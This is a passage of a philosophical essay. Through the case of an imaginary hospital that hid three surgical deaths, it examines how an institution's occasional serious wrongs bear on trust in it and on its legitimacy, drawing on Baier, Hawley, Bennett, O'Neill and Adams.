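# When an Institution's Occasional Serious Wrongdoing Should Reduce Trust in It

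## The question and its terms

Institutions with good records sometimes do something seriously wrong. A police force frames a suspect, a church shields an abuser, or a drug company hides a trial that went badly. People who depended on the institution then have to decide what to think of it, and two branches of philosophy can inform their decision. Philosophers of trust ask when it is reasonable to depend on others who might let us down. Political philosophers ask what makes an institution legitimate, meaning that it has the moral standing to carry on its work, and what can take that standing away. They long asked this mainly about states, but some now also ask it about international bodies, clubs and firms. Questions of both trust and legitimacy have become pressing for the companies that build AI models.

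### A hospital that hid three deaths

An imaginary hospital serves a medium-sized town, employs 4,000 people, and has gone ten years without inspectors finding anything seriously wrong. In the eleventh year, one of its surgeons makes errors that kill two patients. After the second death, the medical director works out the cause and agrees with the chief executive to keep it quiet. They record the deaths as known complications, tell the families the same, and leave the surgeon on the rota. As a result, a third patient dies from the surgeon's errors. Some months later, a theatre nurse writes to the regulator and the story comes out. Throughout this time, the rest of the hospital has set bones, delivered babies and treated strokes as well as before.

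A man scheduled for a hip replacement must now decide whether to keep the appointment. The nurse must decide whether to report the next mistake to her managers or go straight to someone outside the hospital. Both are deciding whether to keep relying on the hospital, and for what. The regulator has a different decision to make, which is whether the hospital should be allowed to stay open.

The two questions can have different answers. The man may cancel his operation and book it in the next town without thinking that the hospital should close. The regulator may find the managers' conduct disgraceful, and would never send a relative there, but may still be right to keep the hospital open because the nearest other emergency department is an hour's drive away.

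In *Institutional Legitimacy*, the political philosopher N. P. Adams discusses two examples that further separate the questions. One is a golf club with a racist membership policy. The people it excludes have every reason to think badly of it and may protest against it, but in Adams's view they may not use force or threats to stop its members from meeting. The other is the mob. An associate might have excellent reason to trust it to keep its word to him, but it would still have no right to exist, because it murders people to get what it wants.

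### Working definitions

In this report, an *institution* is an organised body with roles and rules through which people act together, such as a hospital, a court, a state or a firm. In ordinary usage, the word also covers languages, families and whole economic systems. The narrower sense comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, which describes an organisation as a set of interlocking roles, each with its own tasks and rules, that different people can fill in turn. An organisation also has an informal culture, which may conflict with its formal rules. For example, a hospital's rules can require staff to report every fatal error while its older surgeons teach the younger ones to stick by their colleagues.

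A *serious wrong* is an act or omission that violates important rights or culpably exposes people to grave harm. Leaving the surgeon on the rota after the second death is an example. A *safety failure* is an event in which a product or process causes, or risks causing, the harm it was designed to avoid. It may involve no wrong at all, as when an anaesthetic machine fails the day after passing every check and nobody is at fault. The surgeon's first fatal error may also be a safety failure of this kind, if it was a slip by a competent person taking proper care, but what the managers did afterwards cannot be explained that way.

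The *record* of an institution is everything known about how it has behaved over time, good and bad. The hospital's record consists of ten years of inspection reports, death rates and complaints, and now the concealment. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) warns against general claims that institutions have become less trustworthy, because nobody knows how much untrustworthy conduct goes undetected. For the same reason, ten clean years show only that no wrongdoing came to light, and a hospital that successfully hides deaths will also have a clean record.

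*Reliance* is acting on the expectation that someone or something will perform, with no view of its motives or commitments. People rely on alarm clocks and chairs. *Trust* is reliance that also credits the trusted party with competence and with commitment or good will, so that failure can count as betrayal. The philosopher Annette Baier drew the line at this point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*: a broken alarm clock disappoints its owner, whereas a person one trusted can betray one. The families who accepted the phrase "known complication" had trusted the hospital to tell them the truth, and betrayal is the right name for what they feel on reading the nurse's letter. (Philosophers dispute what exactly turns reliance into trust, and some put it in the motives of the trusted party, others in its commitments.)

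People can rely on an institution without trusting it. A stroke patient brought in by ambulance after the scandal relies on the hospital completely but may not trust it at all. Trust is therefore hard to infer from behaviour. O'Neill observes that people tell pollsters they do not trust hospital consultants and then get cross when their operations are delayed, which she takes as a sign that they trust more than they say. But she allows that people's conduct is poor evidence either way when they have no alternative, so the regulator can learn very little about trust from a full waiting room in a town with one hospital. *Distrust* is a negative judgement of a party's commitment or competence, not just the absence of trust, so someone who moved to the town last week neither trusts nor distrusts the hospital.

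*Trustworthiness* consists of the qualities that make trust in a party well placed. It belongs to the hospital, while trust is an attitude of its patients, so either can change without the other. During the months of concealment, the hospital kept its patients' trust but no longer deserved it, at least where honesty was concerned. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of O'Neill's research for a British assessment of universities, gives her list of what to look for: competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters". That qualification is useful to the man with the bad hip, who can be right to judge both that the orthopaedic team is skilled and that the chief executive is a liar.

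The difference between trust and trustworthiness also explains why winning back trust is a poor goal if nothing else changes. A publicity campaign could refill the hospital's waiting lists without making its operations any safer. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill remarked that trust is valuable to those who place it only if it is well placed, though misplaced trust can be very valuable to people who make a business of deceiving others.

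### Legitimacy as a standing and as a belief

*Legitimacy* is an institution's moral standing to operate or to rule. Adams ties it to the practical question of whether people must let the institution carry on or may coercively interfere with it. A legitimate institution has what he calls a right to function, and others have a duty not to stop it by force or threat. A hospital that treats willing patients and makes no more than the usual mistakes has that right, while the Ku Klux Klan does not, and Adams adds that the Klan lacked it even when it was legal. A licence is therefore only indirect evidence of legitimacy. The regulator in the hospital case can legally revoke the licence, but the moral question is whether the hospital has done anything to justify doing so.

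Many social scientists use the word "legitimacy" differently. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain faith in it, whether or not they ought to (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish the two meanings in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They point out that people who argue over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are arguing about whether it has the right to make rules, not about what anyone believes.

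The hospital's moral standing and the public's belief in it can differ widely. Nearly everyone in town believed that the hospital was fit to operate until the nurse's letter appeared, although the concealment had already done whatever damage it did to the hospital's standing. If the letter had been a malicious invention and the town had believed it, belief would have collapsed without any change in the standing. *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* (Brinkmann 2023) argues for a related conclusion about political power: injustice can defeat legitimacy, and injustice can be hard to see, so people of ordinary ability may be unable to tell whether a power is legitimate. Belief still matters in practice. Buchanan and Keohane think that international institutions will thrive only if the public regards them as legitimate, and a hospital is in similar trouble if neighbours with chest pains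 drive past it, whatever its true standing. From here on, "legitimacy" means moral standing, and "public belief" means what people think of that standing.

Adams (2022), in *The Concept of Legitimacy*, proposes that calling a thing legitimate means saying that it meets minimal standards for things of its kind, given what they are for. These standards do not require excellence, so people should still treat a mediocre hospital as a hospital. For Buchanan and Keohane, judging an institution legitimate but flawed means saying that its critics should try to reform it rather than reject it outright. A regulator who leaves the hospital open has therefore not cleared it of wrongdoing.

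Two terms remain, and they describe how a judgement of either kind can change. A *presumption* is a starting assumption that holds until there is enough reason to reject it. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, suggests that if a friend fails to turn up for coffee, one should presume that she forgot and not that she meant to humiliate anyone. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, define a presumption as a status that puts the burden of proof on whoever would reject the claim. They trace the modern discussion to Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop, who held that there is a presumption "in favour of every existing institution". Whately meant that institutions already in place may stay until someone gives a sufficient reason against them, not that they are probably good. Godden and Walton complain that he never properly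 explained why existing institutions should have this advantage, so anyone who wants to extend it to the hospital needs to explain why the hospital should have it.

A *defeater* is a fact that cancels or weakens a presumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives an example from law. Two parties who make an offer, accept it and exchange something of value normally have a binding contract, but fraud by one of them can undo it. In another example, someone sees a widget that looks blue, then learns that a blue light is shining on it. The widget may still be blue, but the observer has lost the reason for thinking so. News of the concealment might count directly against the hospital, as fraud does against a contract, or it might, like the blue light, leave people unsure how much the hospital's ten clean years should count in its favor.

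### Why "occasional" matters

Suppose that each member of staff has a one in ten thousand chance of doing something seriously wrong in any given year, independently of everyone else. The probability of at least one such wrong among *n* people over *t* years is then 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(*nt*). Over ten years, that is about 1 per cent for a clinic with ten staff and about 98 per cent for the hospital, which has 4,000. These figures are made up, and one employee's wrong is not automatically the hospital's. Still, a rule that withdrew trust after any serious wrong would sooner or later withdraw it from almost every large institution, including those whose staff are individually no worse than the clinic's. At these rates, a hospital of this size would have a clean decade less than one time in fifty, so its admirers might have asked earlier whether its staff were unusually well behaved or were keeping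 quiet about wrongdoing.

O'Neill reaches a similar conclusion without using numbers. Nobody can have a guarantee that others will not betray them, and trust is unnecessary where guarantees exist. Some trust will therefore be misplaced, and a person who cannot accept any betrayal cannot trust anyone.

At the other extreme, trust that no wrong could shake would have stopped responding to evidence. Some philosophers think trust is by nature a little like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Paul Faulkner, who writes that trust can show "a wilful insensitivity to the evidence". Judith Baker gives the example of a person who stands by a friend despite signs of the friend's guilt. Such trust may be admirable in a friend, but it is hard to see how the man with the bad hip would benefit from it.

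The same problem arises for legitimacy. Adams argues that if outsiders could step in by force whenever an institution made a mistake, the burden would be too great and nobody could achieve any complex aim. If they could never step in, they could not stop the mob. "Occasional" describes the cases between these extremes, where the wrongs are few compared with everything the institution does and are not its normal way of getting its work done. Killing is one of the mob's normal methods, whereas the hospital does not heal people by hiding deaths.

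### Three simple answers

The daughter of the third patient thinks one such act is enough to lose trust in the hospital. Anyone can make a surgical error, she says, but two senior people decided to lie, and people who will do that once have shown they can't be trusted. She thinks nobody should have to wait for more deaths before concluding this. She gives weight to the fact that the lie was deliberate, but she also has to account for the arithmetic above and for how her view would affect the next manager who discovers a fatal error. If admitting the error will harm the hospital as much as being caught hiding it, that manager has less reason to admit it.

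The hospital's lawyer argues that only a pattern of wrongdoing should count, and that this was one episode in eleven years, involving two managers who have both now resigned. On the lawyer's account, any organisation with thousands of staff will eventually have such an episode, and a single one cannot show whether the hospital is untrustworthy or unlucky. But a pattern would emerge only after more patients had been harmed, and successful concealment would hide the incidents that would reveal it.

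The chair of the hospital's charity wants people to look at the whole record, because she thinks good deeds balance bad ones. She weighs three deaths and a lie against thousands of successful operations and a stroke unit that has kept many of her neighbours alive. She considers more of the facts than the daughter or the lawyer does. But she has to explain how a life saved in one ward can offset a lie to a widow in another, and why doing its job well for ten years should earn the hospital any credit against that lie.

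Both questions have the same possible answers, but a person can answer them differently. The daughter may never go back to the hospital and still speak at the public meeting against closing the stroke unit.

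## What it means to trust an institution

The families' sense of betrayal is reasonable only if they expected something from the hospital besides a good result. Philosophers disagree about what that something is, and so about what the concealment damaged.

### Good will

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier holds that to trust people is to accept that they could harm you while expecting good will from them, rather than ill will or indifference. She describes a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy food there, and they may count on new guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them.

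People accept this risk because they cannot look after everything they care about alone, so they entrust some of it to others and give them some discretion over it. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, cannot tell the surgeon where to cut. Baier points out that the same discretion lets surgeons and plumbers hide bad work, since they can pass off the result as an honest use of their judgement, keep our trust, and harm us again. The hospital's managers did this when they recorded two deaths as known complications. In Baier's view, trusting surgeons includes trusting them not to mislead us about how they have used their discretion.

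The surgeon's first error therefore need not destroy anyone's trust. Well-meaning people make mistakes, and Baier thinks that trust rarely lasts without some willingness to forgive. The concealment is different because it shows that the managers cared more about avoiding a scandal than about the next patient. It also fails Baier's moral test, under which something is wrong with a relationship of trust if it survives only through threats or a successful cover-up.

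Critics reply that people can trust without relying on good will. Patients trust radiographers they have never met without supposing that the radiographers feel anything for them. Relying on good will is also not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on the good will of his victims but does not trust them.

### Self-interest

The political scientist Russell Hardin gives an account of trust that doesn't require good will. In a passage from his *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that InterPARES Trust reproduces, he says that I trust you because you want our relationship to continue, which gives you your own reasons to take my interests seriously, so that my interests are "encapsulated" in yours. His account seems to fit a hospital, which needs patients and so has an interest in treating them well.

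But patients who know nothing of a death will keep coming. Wanting to keep them gave the chief executive a reason to run safe operating theatres, but also a reason to hide the cause once two people had died. On Hardin's account, patients learn from the scandal that the hospital's interests include theirs only when patients are likely to find out what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar objection, about a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He takes account of most of their interests but ignores the one they don't know he is harming. He is reliable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

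Hardin's account also implies, oddly, that the man with the bad hip may have better grounds for trusting the hospital in the weeks after the nurse's letter than he had before the story broke. The regulator and the newspapers are now watching, so the hospital has a stronger interest in honesty than it has had for years. The man would probably say that he could now rely on it to behave.

### Being counted on

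In 1996 Karen Jones held a view close to Baier's, that trusting people means being optimistic about their good will and expecting them to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. She later dropped the requirement of good will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she came to think that "good will" either meant friendly feeling, which was too narrow, or covered almost any decent motive and explained nothing. On her later view, trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to do what that person needs. They may act on that reason out of love or duty, but they cannot be indifferent, because an indifferent person would not see being counted on as a reason.

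Jones's account explains why the third death was especially bad. The managers knew that the surgeon's next patients would be counting on the hospital to have kept dangerous surgeons away from them, but the managers were not moved by this. They treated the families' belief in what the hospital told them as merely convenient. A competent surgeon whose hand slips, by contrast, may have been thinking only of the patient.

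One objection is that we often trust people who don't know we are counting on them and so cannot respond to our reliance. This matters less for hospitals than for friends and strangers, because the managers knew that people were on the waiting list, even if they didn't know the third patient's name.

### Commitments

Katherine Hawley wrote in 2014 that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. Her account doesn't require them to have any particular motive. The commitment can be explicit or implicit, and it can come with a job. Hawley imagines a colleague who always brings too much lunch and leaves the rest for others. You may come to rely on the leftovers, but if he eats everything one day, he owes you no apology, because he never committed to feeding you.

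On this account, the families do not need to know what the managers felt. The hospital had committed to keeping unsafe surgeons out of its theatres and telling relatives the truth, and it did neither. It broke those commitments whether the chief executive was a coward or sincerely believed that a scandal would scare away people who needed treatment. This helps outsiders, who can usually find out what a hospital committed to do more easily than why its managers failed to do it.

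Andrew Kirton objects with the case of a sailor whose ship had sunk. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to pick up officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers picked up the officers first, and he felt betrayed. The nurse might be in a similar position. If she had promised her managers to raise concerns only inside the hospital, the families could still have trusted her to break that promise. Hawley could answer that the families were relying on nurses' weightier commitment to patients, though it is harder to find such a commitment for the rescuers.

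The accounts disagree most about what the hospital would have to do to deserve trust again. Suppose its new managers report every death on time, but only because an inspector now reads the files each week. For Hawley that is enough, at least as far as reporting deaths goes, and Hardin could accept it too. Baier would call it reliance on fear and would expect the managers to look for ways round the inspector.

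### Can anyone trust a group?

All these accounts start from trust between individuals. Baier listed firms and nations among the parties that people trust, but according to Hawley's *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Baier later doubted that an account based on good will could easily cover organisations. Hawley goes further and concludes that we would lose very little if we stopped asking whether groups are trustworthy and asked only whether they are reliable.

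Hawley first explains why we need both "unreliable" and "untrustworthy" to describe individuals. She relies on the headteacher of a neighbouring school to let noisy children out at midday, which reminds her to stop for lunch. If the headteacher keeps them in one day, the headteacher has been unreliable but has wronged nobody. We need "untrustworthy" for cases where someone failed to meet an obligation. But Hawley thinks we can require institutions, or at least public ones, to be reliable in all the ways that matter to us, so calling a public hospital unreliable is already a complaint.

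She next considers what institutions tell us. A person who asserts something, unlike someone talking in her sleep, takes responsibility for its truth. Hawley compares a group's statement to the reading on a complicated machine. We can hold the people who designed, operate and maintain the machine responsible for its accuracy without thinking that any of them asserts what the dial shows. On this view, the "known complication" explanation the families received was like a reading from a machine that two people had tampered with.

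Hawley accepts that many people direct resentment and the sense of betrayal at groups, but suggests that they should direct them at individuals. They can do this without knowing who the individuals are, just as they can resent whoever wrote graffiti on their front door. Where nobody in particular is to blame, people can still be angry at living in a society whose institutions work badly. So the third patient's daughter can resent the medical director and the chief executive, and judge that the hospital is unreliable. Hawley claims that we can manage without the idea that groups can be trustworthy, and that anyone who wants to keep it has to show what it is for. She does not claim to have proved the idea false.

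In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) takes up that challenge, first conceding that there are reasons to doubt whether anger and resentment toward companies make sense. Many people were angry with BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which killed 11 workers. But some philosophers hold that being angry at a wrongdoer includes wanting him to feel the pain he has caused, and a company feels nothing. Resentment is also a response to a personal slight, and a firm that cuts corners to save money is seldom slighting anyone. Others reply that companies can have a working equivalent of guilt, and Bennett leaves the matter open.

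He thinks we can tell trust in groups from reliance on them without settling that question. A corrupt politician may rely on weak courts to let him off, but it would be odd to say he trusts them. A person who disapproves of profit-seeking drug companies may rely on them to produce a vaccine quickly because it is profitable, and still not trust them. Both people lack confidence in the institutions' commitments.

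Bennett amends Hawley's account. Suppose a friend promises to meet you at the pub and forgets, but turns up anyway because she made the same promise to someone else in the group. She did what she promised you, but only by accident, so you have learned nothing about whether to trust her. Bennett concludes that when we trust people, we expect the commitment itself to motivate them. A group can meet this expectation without having feelings, as long as it can make commitments, act on them, and respond when others give it reasons. A company makes commitments when it signs contracts, and a trade union may change its strategy after its members argue against it.

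Bennett also argues that we cannot always treat trust in a group as trust in its members. People may keep their confidence in an institution after its staff have changed. They may also think well of everyone in a large bureaucracy and still expect its procedures to block them.

Bennett rejects the comparison with a machine as well. Someone who hears that a factory is polluting the river can test the water, read the data the company gave the regulator, or take the company's word. The company chooses its words, so it can use them to mislead people in a way it can't use its waste water. The hospital also chose its phrase. Hawley could answer that two managers chose it, so the lie was theirs. But the families knew neither manager. They believed the phrase because it came from the hospital, and they would have believed it from any other managers.

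In *Empirical and Philosophical Reflections on Trust*, Pouryousefi and Tallant (2022) use survey data to argue against Hawley. During the financial crisis of 2008, Sapienza and Zingales asked a sample of 1,034 American households to rate their trust in various people and institutions from 1 to 5. Banks scored 2.95 and bankers 2.60. Pouryousefi and Tallant argue that if trusting banks meant only trusting bankers, the scores should be about the same. They anticipate the objection that people said "trust" but meant that they relied on banks, so they also look for anger, which they take as a sign of trust. In a survey of 1,066 people about British banks, answers to four questions about anger at the banks' behaviour averaged 3.67 out of 5. When another researcher interviewed 33 bankers about who was responsible for the crisis, the bankers mentioned "banks" most often.

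These figures are weaker evidence against Hawley's view than they seem. She already grants that many people resent groups but thinks they are mistaken, and a survey of how many people do so cannot show that she is wrong. Pouryousefi and Tallant concede that the anger may be misplaced, though they think philosophers should still take an interest in it. The gap between banks and bankers may even support Hawley's view, since it could reflect reliance on a group without trust in its members. In 2008, for example, an American could think very badly of bankers and still expect to get his savings back, because the government insured them.

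Hawley's doubt about resentment therefore remains unanswered, since Bennett partly accepts it and the surveys do not address it. The families can certainly feel betrayed by the two managers, but it is still disputed whether they can also be right to feel betrayed by the hospital. Her further claim, that reliability is all we need, is weaker. Patients want to know how often a hospital has told the truth, but also whether it would do so if nobody were checking, which depends on why it is honest. Hawley could call this a more detailed measure of reliability, but it would still measure the hospital's commitments and how much they influence what it does, which is what Bennett means by trustworthiness. To trust an institution, in this sense, is to be confident that it can meet its commitments and that they will lead it to do so.

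### Distrust and the space between

The man with the bad hip might cancel his operation because his sister lives in the next town and can look after him there. He would then stop relying on the hospital without distrusting it, and its staff would have no reason to feel hurt. If he cancelled because he thought the staff would lie to him about the results, they would have good reason to feel hurt.

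On Hawley's matching account of distrust, you distrust someone to do something when you believe she has a commitment to do it but don't rely on her to meet it. This definition is too broad. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* gives the example of Hilary, who knows that an online retailer has promised delivery by Christmas and is sure it will keep the promise, but buys from a local shop because she likes to support local business. Hawley's definition implies that she distrusts the retailer, which is plainly wrong. The paper therefore adds that the person must hold back because she doubts whether the other party can be relied on. With this condition, the definition gives the right answer for Hilary and for the man whose sister lives in the next town.

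That account may not be enough, as a case from Jason D'Cruz suggests. A financier buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. He thinks the borrowers are committed to repaying and doubts that all of them will, but he seems to be calculating, not distrusting anyone. The hospital's insurers are in much the same position when they set money aside for negligence claims. D'Cruz's own account adds a tendency to keep one's distance from people one sees as malevolent, incompetent or lacking in integrity. This fits the daughter, who will not go near the hospital, better than the insurers.

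A person can reasonably neither trust nor distrust another person or an institution, for at least two reasons. One is that the other party may have made no commitment. Hawley imagines two armed strangers who meet in a desert in the Wild West, where everyone knows there are no rules. One may be confident that the other will not shoot, but he neither trusts nor distrusts him to hold his fire, because nobody there has committed to respecting anyone's life. Similarly, a café owner across the road from a hospital may depend on its visitors for half her trade. If the hospital opens its own café, she may be ruined, but the hospital has not broken a commitment to her.

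The other reason is lack of evidence, and long-standing residents can have as little of it as newcomers. Before the scandal, a pregnant woman in the town trusted the maternity ward because of the hospital's ten clean years. The concealment removes that reason but gives her no reason to think the ward's midwives are careless or dishonest. Until she learns more, she can reasonably withhold judgment about them, even if she has to give birth there.

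### Trust to do what?

Philosophers usually treat trust as a relation between a person who trusts, someone she trusts, and a thing she trusts them to do. In Baier's version, one person trusts another with something she values. This explains how people can fail us by doing too much, like Baier's babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better. Others speak of trusting someone within a domain, such as medicine or money. Reliance works in the same way. Hawley relies on her dog to behave sensibly in public but not to stay off the furniture. So even someone who agrees with her that we only rely on groups, rather than trust them, has to specify what we rely on them to do.

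This makes "Do you trust the hospital?" a poor question. Surveys like the one about banks produce a single general score, so they cannot show whether people who lost trust in banks thought their savings were unsafe or that the banks would sell them bad mortgages.

A wrong in one domain should still reduce trust in another if whatever failed in the first also affects the second, or if people got their reasons for trusting the institution in the second domain through the first.

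Lying easily passes this test. The man with the bad hip probably thinks well of the orthopaedic team because of the hospital's published figures for infections and repeat operations. The managers who falsified the cause of two deaths were also in charge of those figures, so their lie gives him a reason to doubt the figures, even though it had nothing to do with hips. It gives him no reason to doubt what he knows from other sources, such as how well his neighbour walks on the new hip she got there last year. A national register of joint replacements would help him only if someone other than the hospital supplied or checked the entries. He can still believe what the hospital tells him about visiting hours, because the managers lied to avoid blame and have no such reason to lie about those.

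Suppose instead that the wrong had happened in the eye clinic and that nobody had hidden it. A technician skips a calibration check on a laser because he wants to go home, and two patients lose part of their sight. The clinic finds the cause within a week, tells both patients and stops using the laser. This is a serious wrong, and people who need eye treatment have good reason to go elsewhere until the clinic has put things right. But a hip replacement depends on neither the laser nor the technician, and the man's evidence about the orthopaedic team is as good as before. If he cancelled his operation because of the laser, he would be starting on what Baier called "a life-poisoning reaction to any betrayal of trust" (quoted in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*).

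He should still ask why the technician got away with it. If the same small team also maintains the anaesthetic machines, and its supervisor never looks at the logs, the lack of supervision also affects the machines that will be used in his operation.

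## Legitimacy as a presumption that grave wrongs can defeat

The man with the bad hip can cancel his operation on suspicion alone, but the regulator needs stronger grounds to close the hospital because many patients and employees depend on it. The hospital must be either open or shut while the facts are in dispute, so someone must decide which, and who has the burden of proof. Whately's presumption would keep it open unless its critics prove their case. Later theorists explain how such a rule works, and Adams gives a reason to accept it and describes the wrongs that would defeat it.

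### How presumptions work

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *On Presumption* (1983) gave an influential philosophical account of presumptions. As Crummey summarises it, a presumption is an instruction: given that one thing is the case, proceed as if another were true until you have sufficient reason to believe it is not. Courts follow such an instruction when someone has been missing for a set number of years, traditionally seven. The judge treats the missing man as dead, without having to find out whether he is, so that his family can inherit his house. She stops treating him as dead if he turns out to be alive.

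On Ullmann-Margalit's account, a presumption needs two justifications. The first is that a decision is necessary before anyone can settle the facts. This supports having some rule, but not any particular one, since an undecided jury could also reach a verdict by presuming guilt. The second is a reason for favoring one side, which can come from probabilities, values or both. According to Bodlović (2020), in *On the Differences Between Practical and Cognitive Presumptions*, the evidence gives some support to the presumption of death but none to the presumption of innocence. People accept the presumption of innocence because they think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go.

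Bodlović uses an example to show how the parts fit together. Anne is leaving for a meeting, and the forecast gives a 50 per cent chance of rain. The basic fact is that rain is uncertain. The rule is to act as if it will rain when rain is uncertain, and the conclusion is that she should take an umbrella. The forecast is equally good evidence that the day will stay dry, but Anne prefers this rule because getting soaked would be worse than carrying an umbrella she doesn't need.

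Putting the burden of proof on whoever rejects the presumption prevents a deadlock when neither side has proof. In the case of the missing man, an opponent could meet the burden by producing him alive. She could also dispute the basic fact by showing that he wrote to his bank last spring, or argue that the rule does not apply to him because he was on the run and had good reason to keep quiet.

How much she must prove depends on the strength of the presumption, though *On the strength of presumptions* limits that claim to practical presumptions, which people adopt to make decisions. Cognitive presumptions, by contrast, are adopted to gain knowledge. Bodlović's example of a cognitive presumption is a man who sees his cat in a tree and trusts his eyes, although a sceptic tells him that he can never rule out an illusion. The presumption that a hospital may go on operating is practical. It settles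 what the regulator should do for now, but it is not evidence that the hospital is honest.

Crummey thinks that Ullmann-Margalit pays too little attention to the people we presume things about. A defendant can demand that jurors presume him innocent, and he has a complaint if they don't, however easily they reach a decision. Crummey connects legal presumptions with citizens' vulnerability to coercion by the state. If that is right, the people best placed to demand a presumption in the hospital's favour are the nurses and porters whom a closure order would force out of their jobs, and Adams bases his argument on people like them.

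### From free association to a right to function

Adams starts from a problem he takes from Buchanan. Institutions help people coordinate, but people disagree about which institutions are good, which aims matter most and when an institution is too flawed to keep. If everyone obstructed the institutions they disapproved of, none could work for long. People therefore need a shared standard for when to leave an institution alone. Justice cannot be that standard, because people disagree about that too. They need a less demanding standard that people with different moral views can accept, and Adams thinks judgements of legitimacy provide one.

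So far this shows only that a presumption in favour of institutions would be useful. To show that institutions are entitled to one, Adams turns to the rights of individuals. An institution works only because people take up its roles, as surgeons, porters and patients do in a hospital. Each of them has a right to choose how to live and whom to work with, without being forcibly stopped. Doing a job one has freely accepted is an ordinary exercise of this right. Institutions therefore have a prima facie case for legitimacy, one that stands until someone answers it. Because people have freely joined together, the burden of proof falls on anyone who would forcibly separate them.

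People can forfeit rights. A man who attacks a stranger with a knife, for example, loses his right not to be restrained, so passers-by do not wrong him by holding him down. Adams argues that an institution can lose its protection in the same way if it violates people's rights or culpably risks violating them.

A single wrong does not necessarily end an institution's legitimacy, though sufficiently egregious violations of rights do. A man who cuts his brother out of his will from spite acts badly, but nobody may force him to change it. Philosophers call this a right to do wrong. The right protects him from coercion but doesn't make his act permissible. Adams thinks institutions have a similar right, for two reasons. Their members have it as individuals and keep some of it when they act together. Institutions also need room to make mistakes and reform, much as people need room to mature morally.

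Neither reason does much to defend the hospital's managers. The spiteful brother violates nobody's rights, but the managers violated the third patient's rights by leaving a dangerous surgeon on the rota, and no individual has a right to do that kind of wrong. The need to allow room for mistakes is a good defence of the surgeon's first slip but a poor defence of a deliberate lie.

A better defence of the hospital is that most of its staff have not forfeited their rights. Adams derives an institution's right from the rights of the people in it, though he leaves open whether it is simply the sum of those rights. The police may arrest the medical director and the chief executive, but a midwife who knew nothing about the deaths still has a claim against anyone who would bar her from the ward.

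Adams also allows that an institution might lose its protection against punishment while keeping its right to function. This is useful when the wrong is serious but occasional, because a regulator can fine a hospital heavily without having to show that it deserves to close. If the hospital did forfeit its right to function, that alone would not entitle people to do whatever they liked to it.

His account is less helpful to a regulator who learns that the hospital's roof is about to collapse through nobody's fault. Forfeiture generally requires some wrongdoing or culpability, and here there is none, so the regulator would have to justify evacuating the building by appealing to the danger to the people inside.

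Forfeiture depends on what an institution has done, so a loss of public confidence cannot cause it. In *Legitimacy in a Bastard Kingdom*, Applbaum discusses a newspaper story published after the disputed American presidential election of 2000. Its headline described George W. Bush's legitimacy as fragile, and the story reported a poll in which 52 per cent of people said he had won legitimately. Applbaum points out that if being legitimate just meant being believed legitimate, the people polled could only have answered that they didn't know yet, because they hadn't seen the poll's results.

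### The mob, the Klan, the film maker and the golf club

Adams tries out his argument on four institutions: the mob, the Klan, the racist golf club and a company that makes ultraviolent films. He thinks all four deserve moral condemnation. All of them also pursue goals that nobody is obliged to pursue, and this leaves them little room for violating rights. (He gives more leeway to an institution that is uniquely necessary for a morally required goal.)

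A private person who murdered people to get what he wanted would forfeit his right to be left alone, and Adams says the same of the mob and the Klan. Others may stop the members of such an organisation from meeting and acting together until it no longer exists. This goes further than condemning the members individually, since the mob can survive the arrest of any one gangster.

Adams judges the film company and the golf club legitimate, even if they act wrongly and violate some rights, because neither directly uses violence against anyone. As with the club, critics of the film company may picket the cinema but may not lock the crew out of the studio.

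These verdicts depend on the surrounding society, which Adams assumes is a modern and relatively just state. In such a state, a golfer turned away by one club can usually play somewhere else. If every club, school and employer in the region had the same policy, the policy would do far more damage, and the club might have a much weaker claim to be left alone.

An institution can also put its legitimacy in doubt without violence. Adams imagines an advisory body that has no power to enforce anything but whose advice nearly everyone takes. It advises that women should not work outside the home. Most women stay at home, and the few who don't are discounted by employers and have fewer chances of an education. Society systematically violates women's rights because people follow the body's advice, and Adams thinks this is enough to call the body's legitimacy into question.

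Adams expects some readers to reject his verdicts. He replies that someone who thinks the golf club is illegitimate will still have to argue about how badly it violates rights, which is the method he recommends. A more serious limitation is that all four of his cases involve settled practices rather than a good record interrupted by one grave wrong. They support the claim that wrongdoing can forfeit legitimacy, but they do not show how much wrong an otherwise decent institution can do before it loses legitimacy.

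### Persistence, benefit and integrity

Buchanan and Keohane propose three criteria for judging institutions such as the World Trade Organization, in addition to the continuing consent of democratic states. Such consent has no obvious counterpart for a hospital.

The first criterion is minimal moral acceptability, which means that an institution must not "persist in committing serious injustices". Their main example is the violation of human rights, and they keep to the least controversial ones, including physical security, liberty and subsistence. They also warn against assuming that an institution has a duty to provide something merely because it could. For example, a hospital without a hospice has not wronged dying patients unless someone can show that it owed them one.

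An institution that commits a serious injustice and then stops does not "persist" in it. Suppose the hospital's board removes the surgeon on the day it reads the nurse's letter, tells the three families the truth and gives the regulator the files. The managers persisted for some months, but the hospital stopped when its board found out. If the board instead suspends the nurse and tells its lawyers to fight the families, it continues the injustice that the managers began.

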